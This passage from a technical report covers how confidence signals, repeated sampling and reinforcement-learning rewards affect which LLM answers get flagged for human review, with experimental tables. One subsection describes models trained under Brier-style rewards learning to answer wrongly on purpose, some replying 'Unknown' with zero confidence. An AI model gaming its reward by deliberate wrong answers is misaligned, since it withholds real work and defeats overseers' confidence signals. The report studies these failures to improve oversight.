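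Each of these eight configurations answered 1,171 questions eight times, giving 74,944 samples, half of them from the Qwen comparison. The questions came from three competition mathematics sets (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice sets, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science, four options) and MMLU-Pro (several subjects, ten options).

The main measure was the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. Suppose five of eight samples are wrong, and three of those are 48, one is 36 and one is 50. Three of the ten pairs of wrong answers match, so the chance is 0.3. The table gives this figure, averaged over questions, and the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right.

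| Questions | Qwen3 size | Wrong answers match, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Questions mostly wrong, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.30 | 0.49 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.10 | 0.19 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.16 | 0.59 | 31.4% | 4.8% |
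| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.61 | 0.74 | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21.4% | 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.59 | 0.77 | 18.6% | 11.4% |

Wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. This figure slightly overstates the evidence because the two models come from one family and answered the same questions. Only six of the ten differences were clearly above zero on their own. On multiple-choice questions, wrong answers were more concentrated on some options with reasoning on, even though the options were the same in both modes, so the effect is not just due to having fewer possible answers.

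The two modes got different questions wrong, which could have distorted the comparison. Althoubi therefore repeated it using only questions on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. Wrong answers again matched more often with reasoning on in all nine comparisons, and the median difference fell only slightly, from 0.133 to 0.124. The AMC comparison for the larger model, which had shown by far the biggest difference, dropped out because only seven questions qualified.

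Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which most samples were wrong (last two columns). This share fell in all ten comparisons, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. These are the questions on which a majority vote can still go wrong, since a vote almost never fails when most samples are right. On MATH-500, the two effects roughly cancelled. Voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors made with one sample, both for the four configurations that reasoned and for the four that didn't.

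Weighting the votes by confidence added almost nothing. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on every combination of model and question set, a total of 280 tests, and none beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time.

Agreement was slightly worse at ranking answers for review when the models used reasoning. On MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.918 for the smaller model and 0.939 for the larger with reasoning on, compared with 0.952 and 0.956 with it off. On the other four sets combined, the figures were 0.805 and 0.830 with reasoning on, and 0.869 and 0.893 with it off. The pattern was weaker within individual sets, and agreement worked better with reasoning off in only three of the five. An overseer would probably still do better with reasoning on, because the models make far fewer errors. On AIME, reasoning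 raised the larger model's accuracy from 22.5% to 76.3%.

Some low AUROCs on multiple-choice questions are due to guessing, because no signal from the model can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of its GPQA-Diamond answers right. If it could reliably answer some questions and guessed at random among the four options on the rest, it could reliably answer 18.1% of them, and 53% of its right answers were lucky guesses. A perfect signal would rank every reliable answer above the wrong ones, but would rank a lucky guess above a wrong answer only half the time. Its AUROC would be 0.47 + 0.53/2, or about 0.735. Agreement scored 0.605, which is a better result relative to that maximum than relative to 1.

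High agreement can also be misleading on such questions. Althoubi describes work by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. In the same work, shuffling the order of the options cut the accuracy of the majority vote from 50% to 29%, so some of the agreement came from the options' positions. The exact figure of 48% is uncertain because students collected the samples in separate runs without recording the model version.

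### When a high token probability counts against an answer

Althoubi also fitted a formula on MATH-500 that used six signals to predict whether an answer was right. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the weight on the answer's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. With the other five signals held equal, a higher probability therefore raised the predicted chance that the answer was right when reasoning was off and lowered it when reasoning was on. A plausible explanation, given earlier, is that the reasoning has already determined the answer.

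In Althoubi's formula, log-probability had a negative weight in all four configurations that reasoned and a positive weight in three of the four that didn't. The exception was the larger Qwen3 model, with a weight of −0.080 with reasoning off and −0.379 with it on. Althoubi says in the summary that log-probability "predicts" error when reasoning is on, but the formula also includes agreement, so a negative weight doesn't mean that log-probability alone would rank wrong answers above right ones. The weights also come from one fit per model, with no estimate of their uncertainty. Still, the pattern is reason for an overseer who turns reasoning on to check the log-probability signal again before using it.

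### The cost of samples and some cheaper signals

Reasoning makes repeated sampling much more expensive. The two Qwen3 models used an average of 6,324 tokens per answer with reasoning and 1,405 without, so eight reasoning samples take about 50,600 tokens per question. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, OpenAI's budget model GPT-5.6 Luna costs $6 per million output tokens. At that price, eight samples for each of 1,000 questions would cost about $300, enough for 60 reviews at the $5 per review in the earlier example. At GPT-5.5's $30 per million, they would cost about $1,500, more than the $1,000 cost of reviewing 200 answers.

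Answer length can help predict errors without extra computation. Longer answers tend to be wrong more often, because harder problems take more work. In Althoubi's tests, length alone had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93 on MATH-500, but only between 0.52 and 0.80 on the multiple-choice sets. Length predicted errors less accurately on the other sets than on MATH-500 for all eight configurations. Counting hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" had an AUROC of 0.807 for the smaller reasoning Qwen3 model on MATH-500, but this fell to 0.474 after removing the effect of length.

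Althoubi's six-signal formula beat agreement alone by an average of only 0.012 in AUROC over all five sets, and it had no advantage on the four sets that were not used to fit it. The formula was also poorly calibrated when fitted on one model family and applied to another. A version fitted on Gemma-3 and applied to Olmo-3 had an ECE of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for one fitted on Olmo-3. Its AUROC was only slightly lower, at 0.837 compared with 0.870, so the change of model would mainly hurt a team that uses a fixed threshold.

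The seven-signal classifier from the start of the report had an AUROC of 0.833 on 100 answers, but this result also calls for caution. Each answer was chosen by a vote among four samples from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on a school word problem from GSM8K. Kaliaperumal, who ran the study, designed the classifier after seeing which answers were right, and trained and tested it on different parts of the same 100. With so few answers, the 95% margin on the AUROC is about ±0.08, not counting any bias from designing and testing the classifier this way.

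In the same experiment, the correct answer was among the discarded samples in 17 of the vote's 38 errors. Showing reviewers all four answers could therefore make some of these errors quicker to fix.

### Mistakes in grouping the answers

Even grouping by exact match can overcount distinct answers. Some models in Althoubi's tests replied to multiple-choice questions with a computed value instead of a letter, and one appeared to give 20 distinct answers to four-option questions until Althoubi excluded those replies.

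With free text, the model that judges which answers match can split one meaning into two groups or merge two meanings into one. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, LLaMA 2 was asked when a broadcaster launched its digital service. It gave the full date, 1 October 1998, in two samples and only the year in a third. GPT-3.5 put the full date and the year in separate groups, so a correct answer looked like a confabulation. In the 6–3–1 example, splitting the six matching answers into two groups of three would raise the entropy from 0.90 to 1.31, and merging the six with the three would cut it to 0.33. Splitting leads to an unnecessary review, but merging can hide an error by making answers that disagree look consistent.

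The judge is more likely to merge answers that are close in meaning, such as two variants of a protein or two versions of a legal rule. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study this case mathematically in *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*. Their model has three possible meanings and an overseer who knows exactly how often the judge errs on each pair. The key quantity is the judge's edge, which is roughly how much more often it labels answers "same" when they match than when they don't.

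If the judge is equally likely to err on every pair, the number of samples must be large compared with 1/edge^(4/3) to estimate the entropy accurately. If the errors depend on the pair, the requirement usually rises to 1/edge^(3/2) or 1/edge^(8/5). Below these levels, no method can recover the entropy reliably, even though the judge's error rates are known. For an edge of 0.1, the three expressions come to about 22, 32 and 40, but these aren't usable sample sizes because the theory leaves out constant factors.

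GPT-3.5 does much better on short factual answers, where Farquhar and colleagues found that its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. A team working with specialist text can't assume the same, but it can have an expert group the samples for a few dozen questions and count how often the judge model merges answers that the expert keeps apart.

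## Training experiments on how reinforcement learning distorts confidence

The benchmark tests mostly compared finished models, which differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on their confidence. Other researchers have measured confidence before and after a training stage. Training can inflate the scores but keep their order, as in the earlier example where every score was squeezed above 0.9, and an overseer can correct for that by moving the threshold. Training can also scramble the order or push the scores to the same value, which moving the threshold can't fix.

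### Why reward pushes probabilities to the extremes

In pre-training, a model's penalty is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose it sees many questions it can't tell apart, and the answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest. If it gives A probability q and B probability 1 − q, its average loss is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). The slope, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.6, so the loss is lowest when the probability matches the frequency.

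Suppose reinforcement learning gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. If A has a 60% chance of being right and B has a 40% chance, a model that answers A with probability q and B otherwise earns 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q points on average. This average rises with q, so the model scores highest by always answering A (q = 1).

| Probability of answering A | Average log loss | Average reward |
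|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0.60 |

The model's top answer is A before and after training, and A is right 60% of the time. Training raises the accuracy of sampled answers from 52% to 60% because the model stops sampling B, but it also raises the model's probability for A from 60% to 100%.

Until confidence reaches 100%, training can inflate it without changing how the answers rank. For example, if training squares the odds of every answer, confidence rises from 60% to 69% for one answer and from 90% to 99% for another, so their order stays the same. If training continues until both reach 100%, they tie and the ranking is lost.

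Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) claim more generally, in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, that without an explicit reward for variety, any policy that maximises accuracy gives all its probability to a single response. This goes too far, because if ten responses to a question are right, any mixture of the ten earns full reward. Sampling during training can still narrow the mixture, because training raises the probability of correct responses that the model happened to try, so the model tries them more often and explores the others less. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes this as a feedback loop that ends in a confident model that has stopped learning.

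### Confidence before and after post-training

The best-known measurement is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions against how often it was right. The pre-trained model was well calibrated, but calibration was noticeably worse after post-training, which included RLHF. The report plots calibration only before and after the whole of post-training, so the plots can't show which step made it worse. They also don't measure how well the model's confidence ranked its answers by how likely they were to be right, which may not have declined.

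Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why pre-training should calibrate whole answers as well as single words. Suppose that, for a group of questions, a model puts 70% of its probability on its most likely answer, counting all the ways to word it, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its log loss by slightly reducing the probability of all those wordings. Pre-training should find easy improvements like this, provided the model can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing.

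Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration in more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics. They drew 50 answers to each question and used the share in the largest group of equivalent answers as the model's confidence. Pre-trained models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, even the smallest, while many post-trained ones were overconfident. The cleanest comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B. The pre-trained version and one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a third, which was also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a substitute for RLHF that needs less compute and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

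Reasoning disrupted calibration even without reinforcement learning. When pre-trained models reasoned through school word problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. An agreement threshold would therefore have sent many correct answers to review.

If the pre-trained version is better calibrated, a team that still has it can use it to correct the later version's scores. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to do this without changing the model's weights.

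### Do raters and reward models prefer confident wording?

In RLHF, the reward usually comes from a reward model, which learns from human judgments to predict which of two answers people would prefer. If people dislike hedging, a confident tone earns a reward whether or not the answer is right.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that models trained with RLHF used more strengtheners (phrases such as "I'm certain") than weakeners (such as "I think"), while pre-trained and instruction-tuned models did the opposite. The reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for statements with strengtheners. In the human preference data, raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty, but they also chose plain text 9% more often than text with strengtheners.

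*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence, though to varying degrees. It also compared models before and after RLHF on five question sets, including GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and found that the trained models stated more confidence than their accuracy justified on all five.

A harder test compares two wrong answers, one hedged and one direct. A good reward model should prefer the hedged one, since it is less likely to mislead. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested significantly preferred the direct one. A debiasing method reduced this preference, and the amount of hedging the corrected models favoured varied with their actual uncertainty.

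These experiments mainly show that reinforcement learning inflates confidence. If the ranking of answers by confidence stays the same, a new threshold for review can correct for this. But a reward model that gives lower scores to all hedged answers gives the policy a reason to stop hedging, whether its answers are right or wrong. Once all the answers sound equally confident, their wording can't help anyone rank them for review.

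### Tracking confidence through RLVR

In RLVR, a program checks each answer, so the reward doesn't depend on a rater's taste. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, it samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

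Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning switched off, on mathematics problems for about 120 steps. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its confidence scores varied less. Its accuracy rose from 27.5% to 42.5%, so it still got most answers wrong. If people had reviewed only answers with confidence below 0.95, they would probably have reviewed most answers before training and skipped most afterwards.

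The effect on ranking depended on the task. The table gives accuracy and AUROC before and after GRPO. The two mathematics rows are averages over five competition and benchmark sets.

| Test | Accuracy before | After | AUROC before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, token probability | 49.0% | 60.4% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Mathematics, stated confidence | 46.4% | 57.4% | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Code, LiveCodeBench v5 | 22.8% | 32.0% | 0.63 | 0.69 |
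| Code, LiveCodeBench v6 | 19.6% | 27.8% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Code, HumanEval+ | 90.2% | 94.4% | 0.80 | 0.82 |

On mathematics, stated confidence was a weak signal before training and little better than guessing afterwards. Token probability weakened only slightly as a signal. Ma and colleagues' summary gives its starting figure as 0.796, but their five separate results average 0.776, and some of the sets have only 30 problems. On all three code sets, the trained model ranked its answers better than the untrained one, so reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards can improve a model's self-assessment as well as harm it.

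Ma and colleagues' evidence that overconfidence grew is less clear than their evidence that confidence rose. On mathematics, the expected calibration error (ECE) for token probability fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose. They therefore also report a version that counts only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy, and this rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their definition, this version adds up only some of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE. After training it was larger, so they must have calculated the two differently.

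### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

One remedy is to add a calibration penalty to the reward for a right answer, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does. Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict under such a reward. Right answers tend to have higher confidence, so making them more likely also raises average confidence, which an overconfident model needs to lower. When they tried the combined reward on AIME 2024, accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for plain GRPO with stated confidence.

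Their alternative, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), has the model write its answer first and then a confidence score. Training uses correctness to adjust only the words of the answer and a separate reward to adjust only the score. The second reward is higher the closer the score is to a target that combines whether this answer was right with the share of the eight sampled answers to the question that were right.

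Across the five mathematics sets, DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy, about the same as the best GRPO figure. Its ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.372 for GRPO with stated confidence. Stated confidence also ranked answers better with DCPO, with an AUROC on AIME 2024 of 0.914, compared with 0.556 for GRPO. Recombining the two rewards raised ECE to 0.258 and cut accuracy to 57.3%, which supports separating them.

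The theory behind the confidence reward is weaker than these results. Ma and colleagues prove that under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best confidence to report is the true success rate. But the reward they use is the negative distance between the confidence score and the target. If the target were 1 for right and 0 for wrong, this would be the improper rule from the section on incentives, under which a model maximizes its expected reward by claiming certainty whenever its answer is more likely right than wrong. Their target also includes the group's success rate, which moves it away from 0 and 1 and weakens that incentive.

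### When the last word only repeats the reasoning

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, studied tasks that end in a single choice, such as an option letter or "safe" versus "unsafe", and used the probability of that final token as the model's confidence. They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples per task, using either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to produce the correct label directly. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model on CommonsenseQA and on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that they didn't use for training.

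| Version | CommonsenseQA accuracy | ECE | XSTest accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.5% | 16.8% | 83.6% | 15.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.3% | 6.0% | 86.8% | 6.8% |
| GRPO | 83.8% | 14.8% | 86.2% | 13.5% |
| GRPO with a corrected final token | 82.4% | 10.6% | 88.7% | 6.4% |

GRPO improved accuracy and seems to have improved calibration slightly, but ECE fell only because the model was right more often. Its average confidence on CommonsenseQA rose slightly, from 97.3% before GRPO to 98.6% after it. These figures are the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals average confidence when a model is overconfident throughout.

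Yaldiz and colleagues then looked for better-calibrated outputs that training could have reinforced. They sampled 64 responses per question from the original models. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and task, the final token had a probability above 0.99. They conclude that GRPO can't fix calibration because there is nothing calibrated to reinforce. That is only part of the reason, since the reward depended only on correctness and would not have favoured a calibrated response even if the models had produced one.

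They also tested where the near-certainty comes from by replacing the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning from another question that led to a different verdict. The model switched to that verdict in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task, and still gave it a probability close to 1. This is direct evidence for the earlier explanation that the final token mostly copies a conclusion the reasoning has already reached. The models trained with supervised fine-tuning gave their verdict without reasoning first, so some of their better calibration may come from having no reasoning to copy.

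The correction leaves the reasoning to GRPO and trains the final token separately. Training pushes the verdict's probability towards 1 if the verdict was right, and pushes the probabilities of all the options towards equality if it was wrong. This rule is biased towards overconfidence. With two options, a verdict that is right 80% of the time has a target of 1 in 80% of cases and 0.5 in the rest, so the probability that best fits these targets is 90%. At the 88.7% accuracy on XSTest, the bias would be about 5.7 points, close to the measured ECE of 6.4. The bias doesn't change the order of the scores, so an overseer could allow for it by raising the threshold.

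Yaldiz and colleagues measured calibration but not ranking. Scores that all exceed 0.99 could still rank right answers above wrong ones, if right answers tend to get 0.9999 and wrong ones 0.991. The experiment therefore shows that the scores are miscalibrated, but not whether they also became worse at ranking answers.

### How an algorithm can spoil a truthful reward

The training algorithm may also cause overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to forecast whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a given trait of a cell, using results from real experiments. The reward was the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper. With this reward, the model's forecasts still had an ECE of 0.29 when trained with GRPO, but 0.04 or lower when trained with PPO or RLOO.

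GRPO caused the overconfidence by dividing rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose an outcome has a true chance of 70%, and a group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. The 0.9 forecast scores slightly higher if the outcome happens and much lower if it doesn't. The truthful forecast does better on average, with a log score of −0.61 against −0.76. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns every result into +1 for the better forecast and −1 for the worse one. The 0.9 forecast is better 70% of the time, so it averages +0.4, and training favours the exaggeration.

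In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO pushed every forecast to 0.01 or 0.99, the lowest and highest values allowed. This left many forecasts tied, which lowered AUROC to 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the other algorithms. On the gene data, AUROC fell less (0.69 compared with 0.72), so GRPO mostly distorted the confidence values rather than their ranking. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards reduced ECE to 0.036 and restored the AUROC. A team that uses GRPO to train stated confidence has reason to check this setting first.

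### Fewer different answers to compare

Sample inconsistency works only if a model that is unsure gives varied answers. *BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether RLVR reduces that variety by comparing models trained on a stronger model's written solutions with the same models after RLVR. At each of 200 points partway through solutions to AIME problems, the researchers sampled 128 continuations from each model, and another model grouped these by meaning.

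RLVR cut the average number of distinct continuations by about 2 for Qwen3-8B and about 8 for Gemma-3-12B, and the entropy of the groups fell by 0.17 and 0.43, respectively. Different routes can lead to the same answer, so exploring fewer routes may not make a model's wrong answers agree more often. The previous section's comparison of reasoning switched on and off comes closer to measuring that agreement, since wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on.

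A related measure is the chance that at least one of a set of sampled answers is right. *SAGE* reports that, compared with the model before training, two variants of RLVR raised this chance for one sample but lowered it for 256 samples. On some questions, a right answer that used to turn up occasionally has therefore stopped appearing. If the remaining wrong answers agree with each other, they become self-consistent errors.

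Lower entropy doesn't always mean that answers vary less in content, though. In a small artificial training task, *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) traced 29% of the fall in entropy to formatting and other structural words. A team that monitors entropy during training should group answers by meaning before concluding that its review signal is failing.

RLVR can also remove the signal a model gives by declining to answer. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that refusals often drop sharply after this training and that more strongly trained models attempt far more factual questions.

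Saha and colleagues also found that RLVR helped models recover from mistakes. At dead ends in a maze, the probability that Qwen3-8B would turn back rose from 0.7% to 15.4% after RLVR. In mathematics, trained models more often reached the right answer after the researchers inserted a misleading step into their reasoning. Better recovery doesn't mean that the models' confidence scores show which mistakes remain. On 500 mazes, the RLVR model solved 13.0% and the model without RLVR solved 7.6%. When the software blocked moves into walls, the model without RLVR solved 62.6% and the RLVR model only 39.2%, because it had fewer other routes left to try.

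## Training experiments that reward truthful confidence

A reward that depends only on correctness doesn't train a model to state its confidence accurately, so several research groups have added a second reward for the confidence score. The model reasons, answers the question and writes down the probability that its answer is right, and a program checks the answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues named this method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

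If the model's stated confidence is 70%, its reward is 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 for a right answer and −0.7² = −0.49 for a wrong one. If its true chance of being right is p and its stated confidence is also p, its average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model gets the highest average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and giving its real chance of being right as its confidence.

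Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed neither, one or both of those paragraphs, so the model often lacked evidence it needed. The model wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before giving its confidence score. The table compares RLCR with three confidence signals for an RLVR model, including the predictions of a second model of the same size trained to judge whether each answer was right. The table's new questions come from six other benchmarks.

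| Signal | AUROC, HotPotQA | ECE | AUROC, new questions | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLVR, token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLVR, second model as judge | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The RLVR model got 63.0% of the HotPotQA questions right, and its ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate, as happens when a model claims 100% confidence in every answer. RLCR made stated confidence useful and reduced accuracy by less than one point. Still, a team with a fixed review budget could have ranked the familiar questions slightly better with the RLVR model's token probabilities. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the second model also ranked answers better than RLCR (AUROC 0.78 versus 0.67). RLCR's clearest advantage was on new questions, although its ECE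 of 0.21 there is still too high for a team that relies on a fixed threshold.

The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotPotQA was 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the RLVR model to write the same analysis only reduced its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

The weight on the confidence term matters because, under the Brier penalty alone, a model does best by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence of zero (see the section on incentives). That scores 0, while an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success scores −0.21 on average.

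*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out which rewards avoid this problem. The confidence score must follow a proper scoring rule, and a right answer must never earn less than a wrong answer with the same confidence. RLCR only just meets these conditions, because a right answer with confidence c earns 2c more than a wrong one, and that difference is zero when c is zero. Doubling the Brier penalty changes the difference to 4c − 1, which is negative when confidence is below 25%.

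Tan and colleagues trained three small open models with different rewards. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-3B on the hard questions in their version of the modified HotPotQA set and the easy questions in DeepMath, a mathematics set. The second column is calculated from each reward's formula.

| Reward | Average reward for an honest attempt with a 30% chance | Accuracy, HotPotQA (hard) | Accuracy, DeepMath (easy) |
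|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Brier only | −0.21 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus Brier (RLCR) | 0.09 | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness plus double Brier | −0.12 | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.31 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.05 | 19.2% | 33.1% |

Where training only partly reduced accuracy, the loss was greatest on hard questions, as the theory predicts. With the double Brier penalty, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the model's chance of being correct is below 50%. On the HotPotQA set, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. Some models ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

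The damage also depended on the dataset. On a third set, BigMath, the double Brier penalty left accuracy almost unchanged, even on hard questions that the model got right only a third of the time. So an incentive to answer wrongly doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to do so. A log score with a small weight, about 0.19, did no visible damage on any of the sets.

The Brier-log hybrid, the same payoff as the Behavioral Alignment Score from the benchmark tests, meets the theoretical test, but the model trained on it still lost 20 points of accuracy on the easy DeepMath questions. A plausible explanation is that the payoff gives the model little reward for attempting hard questions. An attempt with a 30% chance of being right, reported honestly, scores only 0.05 on average.

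The hybrid penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, which overseers may want. A model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.13 in expected reward by claiming 90% confidence and 0.05 by claiming 50%. Under RLCR it loses 0.04 either way. Tan and colleagues designed a range of rewards with this kind of asymmetry, and the models they trained mostly shifted from overconfident towards underconfident in the expected order. A team for which errors are serious could use one of these rewards to send more answers to review, but RLCR's plain Brier term kept accuracy closer to normal in these tests.

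### Training the score after fixing the answer

A model can't raise its reward by answering wrongly if training applies only to its stated confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model generate each answer first, then state its confidence from 0 to 10. They rewarded only that number, using the log score. They trained with PPO, one of the algorithms that did not cause overconfidence in the gene-forecasting experiment.

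On TriviaQA, this training cut the ECE of Llama-3-8B's stated confidence from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The trained score ranked answers better than agreement among repeated samples or a probe on the model's activations (both had an AUROC of 0.82), and it uses only a few tokens per question.

The gains were smaller on questions from other fields. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66 on the medical exam questions in MedQA and from 0.54 to 0.64 on CommonsenseQA. ECE on CommonsenseQA hardly moved (from 0.28 to 0.29), so a team that checked only calibration would have missed an improvement that helps reviewers. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

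### Models that rarely try a low score

Reinforcement learning can reward a low confidence score only if the model sometimes gives one. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from three open reasoning models on a mathematics training set. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a confidence score below 0.5, and even most of the wrong answers had high scores.

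They prove that training adjusts each score in proportion to how often the model already uses it. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, but states 95% in 99 of 100 attempts and 30% in the other. The reward favours the honest 30%, but training pushes the model towards it about 25 times more weakly than if the model stated each number half the time. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the model still used only a few different scores. Its accuracy was 39.1 points lower on MinervaMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

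Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each training question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 were right, the target would be 0.8 for each right response and 0.3 for each wrong one. These targets average 0.6, the true success rate, and they also teach the model to give right answers higher confidence than wrong answers to the same question.

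About 61% of the confidence targets were exactly 0 or 1, because the model got many questions right every time or wrong every time. Wang and colleagues therefore drew equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that the model would practise using the whole scale. The model learned confidence scores from all of these responses, but reasoning and answers only from the correct ones, so that it would not learn to copy mistakes.

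They tested the trained model on eight mathematics benchmarks, a kind of question familiar to it, and on eight benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, which were new to it. The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Accuracy, familiar | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, new | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 34.4% | 45.4% | 0.657 | 46.9% |
| RLVR | 64.2% | 0.732 | 31.5% | 43.9% | 0.642 | 51.5% |
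| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.799 | 14.2% | 46.4% | 0.612 | 25.5% |
| RLCR alone | 65.3% | 0.824 | 14.5% | 44.0% | 0.694 | 31.2% |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 8.6% | 45.7% | 0.713 | 18.2% |

CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE, the usual measure of calibration, from 46.9% to 25.5% on new questions. But AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612, so the ranking lost more than a quarter of its small advantage over guessing. The model had learned to lower its scores, which brings average confidence closer to accuracy even if the wrong answers don't get the lowest scores. A team that reviews the 200 lowest-scoring answers would probably have found fewer errors after this training, but a team that reviews every answer below a fixed threshold might have benefited, since more answers would have fallen below it.

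Adding RLCR after CalibSFT raised AUROC on new questions to 0.713 and cut ECE further, to 18.2%. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with four other training methods, including Rewarding Doubt and the decoupled method (DCPO) from the previous section. Starting from CalibSFT improved ranking and calibration in every case, with AUROC gains on new questions of 0.008 to 0.046.

The tendency of models to get stuck on high scores doesn't fully explain these results. RLCR alone raised AUROC on familiar questions from 0.719 to 0.824, more than CalibSFT alone did, so the model learned a good deal about its errors without starting from a wider range of scores. The best AUROC on new questions was only 0.739, from CalibSFT followed by Rewarding Doubt. CALIBER, covered in the next section, has the model state its confidence both before and after reasoning.

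### Rewarding the ranking itself

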